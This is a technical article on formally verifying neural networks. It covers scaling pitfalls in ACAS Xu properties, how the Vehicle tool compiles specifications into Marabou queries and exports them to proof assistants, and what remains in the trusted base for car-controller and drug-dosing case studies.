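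A network's file name does not show which kind of input the network takes. MathWorks supplies networks with names such as `ACASXU_run2a_1_1_batch_2000.onnx`. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, uses the same name for the network it combines with the property file `prop_3.vnnlib`.

Suppose an engineer writes the query in feet, but the network expects scaled inputs and nothing applies the scaling. An input of 1500 then represents 1500 × 60261 + 19791.091 feet, or about 27,600 kilometres. The network's scores at that distance are unrelated to its training. The verifier may return a counterexample, which would look absurd when converted into feet. If it returns "unsatisfiable" instead, there is no counterexample to reveal the mistake.

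Scaling twice is harder to notice. If the query contains scaled bounds and the network also scales its inputs, the verifier checks distances of about −0.3 feet. The intruder's heading is about 28 degrees from the ownship's instead of nearly opposite, and both aircraft move at less than half a foot per second. A network might well advise a turn when the intruder is that close, so "unsatisfiable" is a plausible answer. The interval of distances also shrinks from 300 feet wide to 0.005 feet, which probably makes the proof easier to find.

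An engineer can catch both errors by passing one intended encounter through the aircraft's own conversion code and comparing the result with the query's bounds. For smaller errors, testing the ends of each range is better than testing random points inside it.

### Discrete inputs

Scaling at least converts each distance into one number and back again. For discrete quantities, most of the numbers that a verifier considers correspond to nothing at all. The yes-or-no input that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, relaxed from two values to the whole interval from 0 to 1, is the simplest case. Consider a network with one such input:

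f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The function f returns 0 for both "yes" and "no", so the property "the output is below 0.4" is true. But f(0.5) = 0.5, so the relaxed query, f(x) ≥ 0.4 with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, has a solution. This counterexample is an input halfway between "yes" and "no", which the program would never send. As the first section explained, the relaxation can cause false alarms like this one but not false proofs.

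When a meaningless counterexample appears, the engineer can get an exact result by checking x = 0 and x = 1 in separate queries, but ten such inputs would require 1,024 queries. Shrinking the interval until the counterexample disappears would be unsound if it removed a valid answer. A property that applies only to "yes" must use the correct code for "yes", 0 or 1, although the choice makes no difference when the property covers the full interval.

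ACAS Xu's developers avoided this difficulty by training a separate network for each previous advisory instead of giving the advisory to one network as a number, so verifiers don't have to handle an advisory halfway between weak left and weak right. But the choice of network becomes part of the embedding, and a proof about the right network does not apply if the aircraft's software picks the wrong one of the 45 files.

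### Discrepancies in published encodings

Published versions of the ACAS Xu properties differ in several places, but none of these differences is known to have caused a false "verified" result.

The version of CAISAR's example that uses conversion functions sets the mean to 19791.0 instead of 19791.091. For a network trained with 19791.091, this shifts property 3's distance range from 1,500–1,800 feet to 1,500.091–1,800.091 feet, so the query omits about the first inch of the intended range. Testing 1,500 feet exposes the error, while a random distance in the intended range has only a 0.03% chance of doing so.

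Katz and colleagues' property 6 allows distances up to 62,000 feet, but their property 7, which is meant to cover the whole input range, stops at 60,760 feet. Checking the larger range is sound but may include distances the network will never receive. A tool that cut the range off at 60,760 feet would prove less than property 6 states.

In property 4, a slower intruder flies away from the ownship. Katz and colleagues give the intruder a speed of 700 to 800 feet per second, but the table in MathWorks' benchmark example lists 0 to 400. These ranges do not overlap, so a proof for one would be no evidence for the other. The example's program loads its bounds from a separate file, so the mistake may affect only the table.

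Sources also disagree on how to number the networks and their outputs. MathWorks' guide states that the first index in a file name is the time and the second is the previous advisory, but its own example reverses them, as does *Reluplex*. Someone who followed the stated rule for property 10 would load network 5_4 instead of 4_5, and no tool would report an error because both files exist. For the outputs, the main text of *Reluplex* lists strong right third, whereas CAISAR's example lists weak right third and strong right fifth. The order of the turning advisories does not affect property 3, which compares "clear of conflict" with all of them, but it does affect property 5, which requires strong right to have the lowest score.

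The last difference is which networks property 3 covers. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks, those with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory and 60, 80 or 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. To match the competition, MathWorks ran the property on all 45. It found violations in those three and verified the other 42. The agreement on the 42, despite the reversed scores, is good evidence that neither team made a gross sign error. The three violations may not be faults in the networks. The aircraft would pass each other within a second, long before they reached the same altitude, so "clear of conflict" may be the right advice.

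## Vehicle: compiling a specification into verifier queries

People who encode the ACAS Xu properties by hand have to scale every bound themselves, and the published versions contain small errors. With Vehicle, engineers write the property in physical units, include the scaling in the specification, and leave the algebra to a compiler, which they then have to trust rather than their own calculations.

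### The car's specification

The first section gave the car's property entirely in metres. In the full example by Daggitt and colleagues, the network receives scaled readings. Each reading x becomes z = (x + 4)/8, so readings from −4 to 4 metres become numbers from 0 to 1. The output needs no conversion. With shorter names and fewer type declarations, the specification is:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

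scale x = [(x ! 0 + 4.0) / 8.0, (x ! 1 + 4.0) / 8.0]

inRange x = -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25

steady x =
  -1.25 < controller (scale x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . inRange x => steady x
```

`Tensor Real [2]` is the type of a list of two real numbers. `x ! 0` is the current sensor reading and `x ! 1` is the previous one. The last line states that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the quantity called δ in the first section lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.

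Four kinds of declaration connect a specification to the outside world:

- `@network` introduces a network by name and type, without its weights.
- `@property` marks a statement for Vehicle to verify.
- `@parameter` introduces a value that the user supplies later.
- `@dataset` introduces a larger collection of values, such as a set of images.

The user supplies the files and values when running the compiler. In an example from the Vehicle user manual page *Verifying a specification*, the command names an ONNX file for an image classifier and two files of training images and labels, and sets the parameter epsilon to 0.1. The same specification can therefore be reused with a retrained network or a different epsilon.

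A specification can also include checks on its own parameters. For a drug-dosing device, Daggitt and colleagues declared the rates at which a patient's body absorbs and eliminates the drug as parameters, and added properties requiring the two rates to be positive and unequal. If a user enters a negative rate, one of these properties fails.

### What the types catch

Because each tensor type includes its size, the compiler can reject some mistakes before any verifier runs. Looking up `x ! 2` is an error because a list of two readings has only entries 0 and 1. Passing three readings to the controller is also an error.

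The listing in the main Vehicle paper contains two mistakes that a compiler would catch. Daggitt and colleagues define a name for the current position but later use a different, undefined name for the current sensor reading. They also declare the output condition as a function of the network's single output, although the condition looks up two sensor readings. Their 2026 listing has neither mistake.

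Types do not record what the numbers mean. Swapping `x ! 0` and `x ! 1` produces a well-typed specification of a different property, and so does writing a bound in feet. Types also cannot distinguish between the 45 ACAS Xu networks, because each takes five numbers and returns five.

### From the specification to two queries

*Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how the compiler turns a specification into queries. For the car, this takes five steps.

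1. **Expand the definitions.** The compiler replaces `scale`, `inRange` and `steady` with their contents. The property becomes: for all x₀ and x₁ between −3.25 and 3.25,

   −1.25 < f((x₀ + 4)/8, (x₁ + 4)/8) + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25.

2. **Negate the property.** The compiler now looks for readings in the same range that make the middle expression at most −1.25 or at least 1.25.

3. **Name the network's inputs and output.** A verifier has variables for what enters and leaves the network, but its queries cannot contain an expression such as f((x₀ + 4)/8, …). The compiler creates new variables z₀, z₁ and y, writes y in place of the expression, and records the equations z₀ = (x₀ + 4)/8 and z₁ = (x₁ + 4)/8.

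4. **Eliminate the quantities in metres.** Solving the two equations gives x₀ = 8z₀ − 4 and x₁ = 8z₁ − 4. Substituting these into the ranges gives

   0.09375 ≤ z₀ ≤ 0.90625 and 0.09375 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.90625.

   Substituting them into the output expression gives

   y + 2(8z₀ − 4) − (8z₁ − 4) = y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ − 4.

5. **Split the alternatives.** Moving the 4 to the other side leaves two queries with the same ranges:

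   - y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≥ 5.25
   - y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≤ 2.75

The property holds if and only if both queries are unsatisfiable. A controller that always made δ zero would give y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ = 4, halfway between the two limits. Daggitt and colleagues print Marabou queries that agree with this calculation, although they write the first query as −16z₀ + 8z₁ − y ≤ −5.25. It would be difficult to recognise a six-metre road from those numbers alone.

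The car's scaled bounds are exact, because 0.09375 is 3/32 and 0.90625 is 29/32. Dividing by ACAS Xu's range of 60,261 feet gives decimals that do not terminate, so a compiler that writes out these decimals must round them in the safe direction. It could instead avoid the division by writing 60261·z ≥ −18291.091.

### One wrong substitution

Suppose a bug drops the −4 when the compiler replaces the previous reading, so that x₁ becomes 8z₁ everywhere. The range of z₁ becomes −0.40625 to 0.40625, and the output limits become 9.25 and 6.75. The ideal controller still outputs 4, so the query for outputs of at most 6.75 has a solution. The engineer receives a counterexample but finds nothing wrong with the car when running the original controller on it.

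If the same bug affects only the range of z₁, the output limits stay at 5.25 and 2.75 and the ideal controller passes. But the scaled range now represents previous readings from −7.25 to −0.75 metres. The queries leave out every reading above −0.75, which is about 62% of the intended range. A bad controller can then pass too. Written in metres, one example is

f = x₁ − 2x₀ + ReLU(x₁ + 0.75).

For this controller, δ equals ReLU(x₁ + 0.75). This is zero for every previous reading the queries cover, so both queries are unsatisfiable. But when the previous reading is 3.25, δ is 4. The car's next position is then between 2.25 and 5.75 metres from the centre of the road, depending on the wind and the sensor errors, and the road's edge is only 3 metres from the centre.

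A user can find this bug by scaling one ordinary pair of readings and comparing the result with the query's bounds. Two readings of zero become (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the faulty range. Vehicle's users do not normally see the queries, but according to its manual, the compiler can print them or save them as text files.

### Larger specifications

The car is an easy case because each reading corresponds to one network input. Suppose instead that a network receives only z, the sum of two quantities a and b that are each between 0 and 1. Substituting z − b for a eliminates a but leaves b. The limits on a and b then require b to be at least 0 and at least z − 1, and at most 1 and at most z. A suitable b exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper limit, which means z is between 0 and 2. This method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes a variable from a set of inequalities without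 changing which values of the other variables are possible. Daggitt and colleagues combine it with ordinary substitution.

The compiler must also transform conditional expressions. It rewrites "0 ≤ (if c then a else b)" as "(c and 0 ≤ a) or (not c and 0 ≤ b)". The condition c may itself use the network, so one line of a specification can expand into several queries.

Compiling properties of image networks can be slow, because if a property adds a fixed image to a variable image, the compiler could write a separate equation for each of several thousand pixels. Vehicle instead keeps each tensor as a single variable where it can, and solves one equation. When Daggitt and colleagues forced the compiler to work entry by entry, compilation soon became impractical for robustness properties, which require a classifier's answer to stay the same under small changes to its input. With whole tensors,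 compilation time grew in proportion to input size in tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs. Vehicle compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds.

A specification may also use the same network more than once. For example, a network f is *monotonic* if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), so the verifier searches for a counterexample with x ≤ y and f(x) > f(y). Each use requires another copy of the network in the query, which can increase the solving time exponentially. The compiler therefore merges two copies if the constraints imply that their inputs are equal.

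If a bug in this optimisation merged the two copies in the monotonicity query, the verifier would search for an input with f(x) > f(x). No network has such an input, so Vehicle would report every network as monotonic. Losing an equation is less dangerous than adding a false one. If the compiler dropped the car's equation z₀ = (x₀ + 4)/8, the reading would no longer restrict the network's input, but this could only cause false alarms.

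### Combining the answers

Few verifiers accept arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or", so a compiler usually has to put each alternative in a separate query. Vehicle stores the queries in a tree whose branching points record whether the results below them combine with "and" or "or". It then combines the verifier's results according to the tree to determine whether the original property holds.

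A mistake in the tree can produce a false result even if every query and answer is right. The car's property requires both queries to be unsatisfiable. Suppose a bug made Vehicle accept the property when only one was unsatisfiable. A controller for which δ is always 2 gives y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ = 6, so the query for values of at most 2.75 is unsatisfiable. Vehicle would report this controller as safe, although it violates the property at every reading.

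The tree must also record which verifier answer counts as success for each query. Vehicle's manual gives the example of a property requiring that f(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x and that f(y) ≥ 0.75 for some y. To establish the first part, the verifier must find that f(x) < 0.5 has no solution. To establish the second, it must find a solution to f(y) ≥ 0.75. Certificates of unsatisfiability cover only the first answer, not how Vehicle combines it with the second.

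### Specifications that Vehicle rejects

Vehicle's language can express specifications that verifiers can't solve. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and searches for a single set of values that satisfies them, so Vehicle rejects two kinds of specifications.

**Non-linear constraints.** A specification cannot multiply two quantities that both vary, as in the manual's examples of a precondition x·x > 2 and another that uses x·y. It can multiply by a parameter because the user has already fixed the parameter's value. The same limit applies to the conversion into network inputs. Vehicle can handle the car's scaling because it only adds and divides by constants, but if a network received the cube of a reading, the compiler could not produce a linear query. An ACAS Xu specification also could not start from the positions of the two aircraft, because calculating their distance requires a square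 root.

A verifier that searches for a single set of values cannot check a property with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every number y there is an input x with f(x) = y". To disprove it, the verifier would need to find a y that f never returns, which means ruling out every x for that y. The restriction does not apply to a choice from a finite list, because the compiler can expand "some output i among five" into five alternatives.

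The alternation is not always obvious from the text. The statement "for every y, it is not true that f(x) differs from y for every x" contains no "there exists", but it means the same as the rejected example. An engineer can also create the problem by reusing a definition. A helper function that expresses that a number is a possible output of f causes no problem when applied to 0 and 1, but it produces the forbidden combination when applied to every y.

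In *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers* (2023), Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues use the type checker to explain such rejections. It labels each numerical expression as constant, linear or non-linear, and each logical expression by the quantifiers it contains. A linear expression times a constant is linear, and the product of two linear expressions is non-linear. If the resulting label is unacceptable, the type checker produces an error message from its record of how the labels arose. For the helper function, the message gives the line and column of the inner quantifier, the function call and the outer quantifier.

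The type checker's labels are conservative, so a compiler that relies on them can reject valid specifications. For example, `[x * x, 0] ! 1` always equals zero, but the type checker labels it non-linear because the list contains x·x. To avoid this, a compiler can first try to simplify the specification and run the analysis only if that fails, although the error messages are then sometimes inaccurate. A rejected specification produces no queries, so it cannot lead to a false "verified".

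### Strict inequalities

Marabou's constraints include their endpoints, so it cannot distinguish "greater than 1.25" from "at least 1.25". This does not affect the car's queries, because the property requires δ to be *less than* 1.25. Its negation is that δ is *at least* 1.25, which Marabou can express exactly.

The car would also be safe under the slightly weaker property that δ is at most 1.25, because in the Agda model by Daggitt and colleagues, a car exactly three metres from the centre is still on the road. But the exact query for that property would be whether δ can be greater than 1.25. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" would be sound, but it might cause a false alarm because it adds the case δ = 1.25.

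Whether such a replacement is safe depends on where it occurs:

| Place where "<" becomes "≤", or ">" becomes "≥" | Effect | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Query for a "for all" property | Allows more counterexamples | Yes |
| Precondition of a "for all" property | Covers more inputs | Yes |
| Conclusion of a "for all" property | Accepts more outputs | No |
| Query for a "there exists" property | Allows more examples | No |

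The last row matters because Vehicle also accepts properties that require only one suitable input. Take f(x) = −ReLU(x), whose output is never positive. The property "f(x) > 0 for some x" is false. If the query uses f(x) ≥ 0 instead, the verifier returns x = 0 and the property appears to hold. Evaluating the original condition at x = 0 exposes the error, and using f(x) ≥ 0.001 in the query prevents it.

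Daggitt and colleagues ran into Marabou's limitation with strict inequalities when they verified the drug-dosing network. Their property requires the drug's concentration to be at most a safe limit, so its exact negation, that the concentration is above the limit, is a strict inequality. They report that they had to adapt the specification for this reason, and that the published properties are sufficient for their main theorem.

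### Evidence that the compiler is correct

The best evidence that the early steps are correct is a theorem that Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues proved in Agda in 2023. Their procedure expands definitions, rearranges conditional expressions and introduces variables for the network's inputs and outputs. They defined mathematical meanings for specifications and for the formulas the procedure produces. They then proved that a specification that passes the type checks is true exactly when the resulting formula has a solution, whatever function the network computes.

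The theorem covers only "there exists" specifications, although Daggitt and colleagues consider the extension to "for all" minor. The network in the proof takes one rational number and returns one. The resulting formula still contains the problem-space variables, so the theorem does not cover the substitution x₀ = 8z₀ − 4 or the scaled bounds. The theorem is about a procedure written in Agda, but the compiler people run is written in Haskell.

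Later papers differ on how much more has been formally proved. In the main Vehicle paper, Daggitt and colleagues state that they have proved in Agda that compilation is sound both for the verifier and for training. They also report a proof that the queries and the *loss function*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, are logically equivalent "in some general sense". But in a 2026 revision of the compilation paper, retitled *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, they give a pen-and-paper argument for soundness and leave a fully formal proof to future work. The revision describes the complete algorithm, including the elimination of problem-space variables, so it is probably the better guide to what remains unproved.

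The pen-and-paper argument is mainly about the equations that the compiler records when it meets a use of the network. The compiler finds such an equation inside one part of a formula but attaches it to a larger part. Moving a constraint this way could change a formula's meaning, but here each equation restricts only a variable that the compiler has just created. Some value of that variable satisfies the equation for any readings, so the equation rules none out. The other steps change the formula locally, and each can be checked separately. Only the equation solver rearranges numerical expressions, so the algorithm's numerical soundness depends on the solver.

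This is a good argument for the design, but it cannot rule out a programming error such as the incorrect substitution for the car. The paper's experiments don't test for such errors, because they measure compilation time. A useful test of correctness would be to compare Vehicle's 42 ACAS Xu queries with the hand-made encodings and investigate every difference too large to be rounding error.

Daggitt and colleagues report that the parts of Vehicle that connect it to training tools and verifiers contain 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 lines of Python. The training code does not affect the queries, so a verification result depends on only part of this code, but the compiler is still a large program.

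### What the user still has to get right

With Vehicle, an engineer writes one specification for training a network, verifying it and using the result in a proof assistant. Otherwise, the engineer normally writes the specification three times and judges informally whether the versions agree. The compiler handles negation, scaling, input numbering and splitting into queries, all of which caused errors in the examples in earlier sections. An expert on cars or aircraft can also read the specification without knowing how the network encodes its inputs.

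The compiler cannot check that the scaling in the specification matches the scaling in the deployed software. Suppose the car's software uses (x + 5)/10 instead of (x + 4)/8. A reading of 3.25 metres then becomes 0.825, which the network treats as 2.6 metres. In general, the network responds as if every reading were 20% smaller. Even a controller that made δ zero under the intended scaling would now give

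δ = 0.2 × (2x₀ − x₁).

If the current reading is 3.25 and the previous reading is −3.25, δ is 1.95, above the permitted 1.25. A test with two readings of zero would not reveal the mismatch, because both formulas turn zero into 0.5.

The user must also supply the right network file and not change it during verification. According to its manual, Vehicle loads the network repeatedly and does not detect changes between loads. Vehicle also does not check whether the verifier supports every layer in the network.

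Vehicle's language treats networks as functions on real numbers, but deployed networks use rounded numbers of 4 to 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues say that handling this difference is an open problem. They are still exploring how Vehicle could use certificates, so for now Marabou's search procedure and the compiler both remain in the trusted base.

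## Vehicle: exporting a verified property to a proof assistant

Marabou's answers to the car's two queries cover only how the controller responds to a single pair of readings. To prove that the car stays on the road forever, an engineer has to combine them with a model of the wind, the sensor and the car's motion in a proof assistant. Vehicle translates the specification into the proof assistant's language and includes the verified property as a fact that the proof assistant accepts without checking.

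### A function without a definition

In the exported file, the network has a name and a type but no weights. The core of the car's Rocq file is:

```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

`Parameter` declares a function by giving only its type, and `Axiom` introduces a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The file also defines `safeInput` and `safeOutput`, the conditions that the car's specification places on the readings and on δ. An engineer can use `safe` in the induction proving that the car stays on the road, but cannot calculate the controller's response to any particular reading in Rocq.

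In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues described exports to four proof assistants and proved the car's safety in each:

| Proof assistant | Network | Verified property | Consults Vehicle's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Postulated function | Statement with a macro in place of a proof | Yes |
| Rocq | Parameter | Axiom by default, or a lemma | Only for the lemma |
| Isabelle/HOL | Fixed function in a locale | Assumption of the locale | No |
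| Imandra | Opaque function | Axiom | No |

A macro is a program that Agda runs while it checks a file. This one calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored verification result in a folder called the cache. Agda's standard library has no standard definition of the real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as rational numbers. Daggitt and colleagues consider this sound unless the network contains an operation such as tanh, which can turn a rational input into an irrational output.

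When Vehicle exports a property to Rocq, it writes a plain axiom by default, according to its manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant). If the user supplies the cache, Vehicle writes a lemma instead, and Rocq runs the same kind of lookup whenever it checks the lemma's proof.

A *locale* in Isabelle/HOL is a named context with its own assumptions. Theorems proved inside it apply to any controller that has the assumed property, so Vehicle doesn't have to add an axiom to the whole development. Isabelle does not read the cache, so the user has to make sure that the exported file still matches the specification and the network.

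Imandra's tensor type does not record how many entries a tensor has. The axiom in the car's Imandra file therefore applies to tensors of any shape, although Marabou checked only pairs of readings. The definitions in the file use only the first two entries, so the difference is probably harmless for the car.

### What the cache records

Proof assistants recheck files constantly, in Agda's case often several times a minute. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues reported that Marabou needed about 20 seconds for the car's queries, with a network of more than 20,000 nodes. Larger problems can take days. Vehicle therefore verifies once and stores the outcome. According to Vehicle's manual, the cache contains:

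- an index of the properties, with the location and hash of the specification, the networks and the datasets;
- the text of every query;
- a plan for combining the answers to the queries;
- a result for each property, true or false;
- any counterexamples or examples that the verifier found.

A *hash* is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. The command `vehicle validate` recalculates the hashes of the networks and datasets and compares them with the index. If someone retrains the controller and saves it under the same name, the hashes differ and the proof fails at the next check.

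Matching hashes show that the files have not changed since Vehicle recorded them, but they are not evidence that the stored result was right. If Marabou misread the network or Vehicle's compiler produced the wrong queries, the cache could contain an incorrect "true" and the hashes would still match. The cache also contains no certificate that a proof checker could examine.

The check can miss some changes. Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the exported file or when that file changes, so it can miss a change to the network during a session. If a training script overwrites the network file during verification and someone later restores the old version, the hash can match a network that Marabou did not fully check. The manual also doesn't mention a hash of the result file, so anyone who can edit the folder may be able to change the result from "false" to "true".

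Someone could also edit the exported Agda file, for example so that δ must be within 0.25 instead of 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that Vehicle could not detect such an edit. Vehicle stored a hash of the generated code but could not check the file against it, because an Agda macro had no way to identify the file that called it. Exported files now begin with a warning not to modify them.

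### Computations and propositions

Before it can export a specification, Vehicle has to resolve an ambiguity. In its language, every true-or-false expression has the type `Bool`. Proof assistants such as Agda and Rocq distinguish between a Boolean, which a program can compute, and a proposition, which someone has to prove. A short example, adapted from Daggitt and colleagues, needs both:

```
flip b = not b
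step x = if flip (x <= 0) then 1 else 0
safe   = flip (forall x . f x <= step x)
```

The condition of an `if` must be a Boolean, because the program has to choose a branch. The statement in the last line must be a proposition, because no program can try every real number and the proof assistant has no definition of the network f. The function `flip` therefore needs two versions.

Daggitt and colleagues reuse Vehicle's type-checker to work out whether each logical operation is Boolean or propositional. The compiler first replaces each operation with an ambiguous one that could be either. The type-checker then applies two rules, that an `if` needs a Boolean and that `forall` produces a proposition, and a constraint solver works out the consequences. The definition of `flip` doesn't determine its kind, so the compiler leaves it open. A final step, specialisation, makes a separate copy of `flip`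 for each way the specification uses it. If a user puts a `forall` inside the condition of an `if`, the two rules conflict and the compiler should report an error.

Daggitt and colleagues state a soundness theorem for this pass. If the pass succeeds on a well-typed specification, the result is also well-typed and differs from the original only in its Boolean expressions. Each Boolean expression becomes one or more expressions with the same meaning.

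The proof is a paragraph of ordinary prose. It assumes that the implementations of the type-checker, the constraint solvers and specialisation are sound, so the theorem is mainly an argument that the design is correct if these parts are. The proof also assumes that both replacements for each ambiguous operation are correct. In the paper's listing, the Boolean replacement for "implies" is "or", but "false implies false" is true, while "false or false" is false. This is probably a misprint, but the proof does not rule out the same mistake in the compiler.

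The theorem covers the translation into an intermediate language. A separate part of the compiler writes the text for each proof assistant, using 720 to 981 lines of Haskell per target. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not formalised the correctness of this export.

### The drug-dosing device

The model of the car uses discrete time steps. To test the method on a continuous system, Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq to verify a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the drug's concentration in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. To show that the specification could be met, they used Vehicle to train a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

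After a dose D, the model gives the concentration at time t as

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and V is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

The system theorem is that the total concentration from any number of regular doses never exceeds a safe limit. Its proof needs one property of the network: for every valid input, the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose is at most the limit.

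The proof uses induction on the number of doses. The interval between doses must be at least the time to the peak, so every earlier dose is past its peak when the device gives the next one. The earlier doses' contribution then only falls, and the new dose never adds more than its own peak. The total therefore stays below the sum that the network property limits. The complete Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines.

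The exported file sets kₐ to 4.5, kₑ to 3.5, V to 10, the limit to 30 and the interval to 2. The peak involves two exponentials, about 0.41495 and 0.32274, which have no exact decimal form. The specification rounds the first up to 0.415 and the second down to 0.3227. This slightly overestimates the peak, so the approximation is sound. A dose of D adds at most 0.04154·D to the concentration. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Rocq that the exponentials lie within the stated bounds.

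The published specification requires the sum to be at most 30 and the dose to be at least 0. As described earlier, Marabou cannot express the exact negation of "at most". Changing "at most 30" to "less than 30" avoids the problem, but no network could satisfy that at a concentration of exactly 30, where even a dose of zero gives a sum of 30. The exported file therefore contains three adapted properties:

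- for concentrations up to 29.7, the sum is less than 30;
- for concentrations from 29.7 to 30, the dose is less than 0.001;
- for all concentrations from 0 to 30, the dose is greater than 0.

These exported properties contradict the premise of the system theorem as the paper prints it. The premise is that the sum is at most 30 for every concentration up to and including 30, but at exactly 30 the third property requires a positive dose, which makes the sum slightly more than 30. The published versions of the properties, which use "at most" and "at least", are sufficient for the theorem.

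The excess is less than 0.00005, and a different argument would complete the proof. With these values, a dose's contribution falls below 1% of its peak by the time of the next dose. After the first dose, the modelled concentration is therefore never near 30 when the network chooses a dose, so the first property is enough. If the first dose falls in the top range, it is too small to matter. Someone would have to add this argument to the proof.

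The paper's command for verifying the network also swaps the two rates, setting kₐ to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5. Vehicle stores the parameters in the cache and copies them into the exported file, so the printed command and file probably come from different runs. At a concentration of zero, a dose of 800 produces a peak of about 25.8 with the command's values and about 33.2 with the exported ones. A real mismatch would be dangerous, because Marabou could accept that dose under the command's values while the Rocq proof assumed that the network was safe under the exported ones.

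A claim that the real device is safe rests on all of the following:

- Rocq's own proof checking, and definitions in the exported file and its tensor library that match Vehicle's;
- Vehicle's compiler, which writes both the queries and the Rocq file;
- Marabou's parser, preprocessing, search and arithmetic;
- the three network properties, which the exported file states as plain axioms, so Rocq does not even compare hashes;
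- a correct proof that these properties supply the theorem's premise;
- the use of the same network in the device, and rounding errors too small to matter;
- correct values of kₐ, kₑ and V for the patient, and a limit that is medically safe;
- a model that treats the body as a single container, and whose total leaves out any drug already in the blood before the first dose;
- doses at regular intervals, in the amounts that the network chose;
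- accurate measurements within the verified ranges, which include temperatures from 36.5 to 40, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100.

### Why a false property rarely causes a contradiction

An axiom is dangerous in a proof assistant because a contradictory one makes every statement provable. A false property of a network usually causes no contradiction that would expose the error, because the proof assistant has no other information about the network.

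If Marabou wrongly reported that the car's controller satisfies its property, someone could derive a contradiction in Rocq only by showing that no function satisfies that property. But a function that returns x₁ − 2x₀, with both readings in metres, does satisfy it, because δ is then always zero. The three properties of the drug-dosing network are also consistent, because a device that always gives a dose of 0.0005 satisfies them all.

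The system theorem therefore remains valid. In effect, it states that the car is safe with any controller that has the property. The deployed controller lacks the property, so the theorem does not apply to it, but nothing in Rocq distinguishes this case from one where the controller has the property. Isabelle's locale makes the condition explicit but doesn't help determine whether the real network meets it.

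Contradictory axioms are exceptions. If a translation error required δ to be both above 1.25 and below −1.25, no function could satisfy the axiom. The engineer could then prove both that the car stays on the road and that it leaves the road, but might look only for the first proof. False statements about visible numbers are also contradictory. If an exported file set kₐ to −1 and included the axiom that kₐ is positive, Rocq could refute the axiom by arithmetic.

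An engineer can show that the exported properties don't contradict each other by proving that some simple function has all of them. In Isabelle, this means instantiating the locale with that function. The proof can succeed even if the deployed network lacks the properties.

The car's Rocq file seems to contain an error that causes no contradiction. Vehicle's specification scales each reading x to (x + 4)/8, as do the Agda and Imandra files that Daggitt and colleagues print. The Rocq file omits the brackets around the sum. Rocq divides before it adds, so the file's definition means x + 4/8, or x + 0.5.

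The exported axiom therefore concerns different network inputs from the verified property. The specification scales a reading of 2 metres to 0.75, but the Rocq definition scales it to 2.5. A controller that computes 4 − 16z₀ + 8z₁ from its scaled inputs satisfies the verified property, because δ is zero for all readings under the correct scaling. With the Rocq definition and two readings of 2 metres, δ is −14, so the axiom is false for this controller.

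If the engineer's model of the car uses the exported scaling, the induction still works, but it proves the safety of a car whose software adds 0.5 to each reading. If the engineer writes the correct scaling separately in the model, the axiom no longer matches the model and the proof gets stuck, which exposes the mistake. Testing at zero would not reveal it, because both formulas give 0.5 there, but trying to prove in Rocq that a reading of 2 scales to 0.75 would. The omission may be limited to one version of Vehicle or to the printed file.

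### The case for trusting the export

Daggitt and colleagues think a specification is unlikely to mean different things in Vehicle and in the proof assistant, because Vehicle's language is so small. They add that specialisation simplifies specifications further before export.

The small size of Vehicle's language seems a weak reason on its own to trust the translation. A small language has fewer constructs to mistranslate, and people can read most exported files in full, but the missing brackets affect ordinary arithmetic, which even the smallest useful language needs. The query compiler has also had a basic error. Release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang* list a fix in version 0.2.0 for properties without quantifiers over infinite sets, which Vehicle had negated incorrectly when it wrote Marabou queries. That fix is old, so the error is not evidence against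 the current version. A machine-checked proof or a systematic comparison of the four exports would be a better reason to trust the translation.

Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace trust in the verifier with certificates that the proof assistant checks itself. For Imandra, they propose importing Marabou's proofs through the existing verified checker. For Isabelle, they suggest instantiating the locale with the actual network and a proof that the network satisfies the locale's assumptions. These plans were future work when their paper appeared in August 2026. The July 2026 version of Vehicle's manual describes no way to import a certificate, and even Rocq's lemma relies on the cached result if the hashes match.

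The Isabelle plan also requires defining the network inside the proof assistant, which Daggitt and colleagues consider impractical for realistic networks. A Marabou certificate applies only to a matrix, bounds and ReLU constraints, so someone would still have to prove that together these represent the network and the negation of the exported property.

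## CAISAR and DNNV: changing the network so that the property fits the verifier

Vehicle puts the whole property into queries and does not change the network file. This works only if the verifier accepts the resulting constraints. Some verifiers accept only a single network, only simple bounds on single outputs, or only queries about whether a classifier keeps the same label. DNNV and CAISAR work around these limits by adding layers to the network that encode part of the property.

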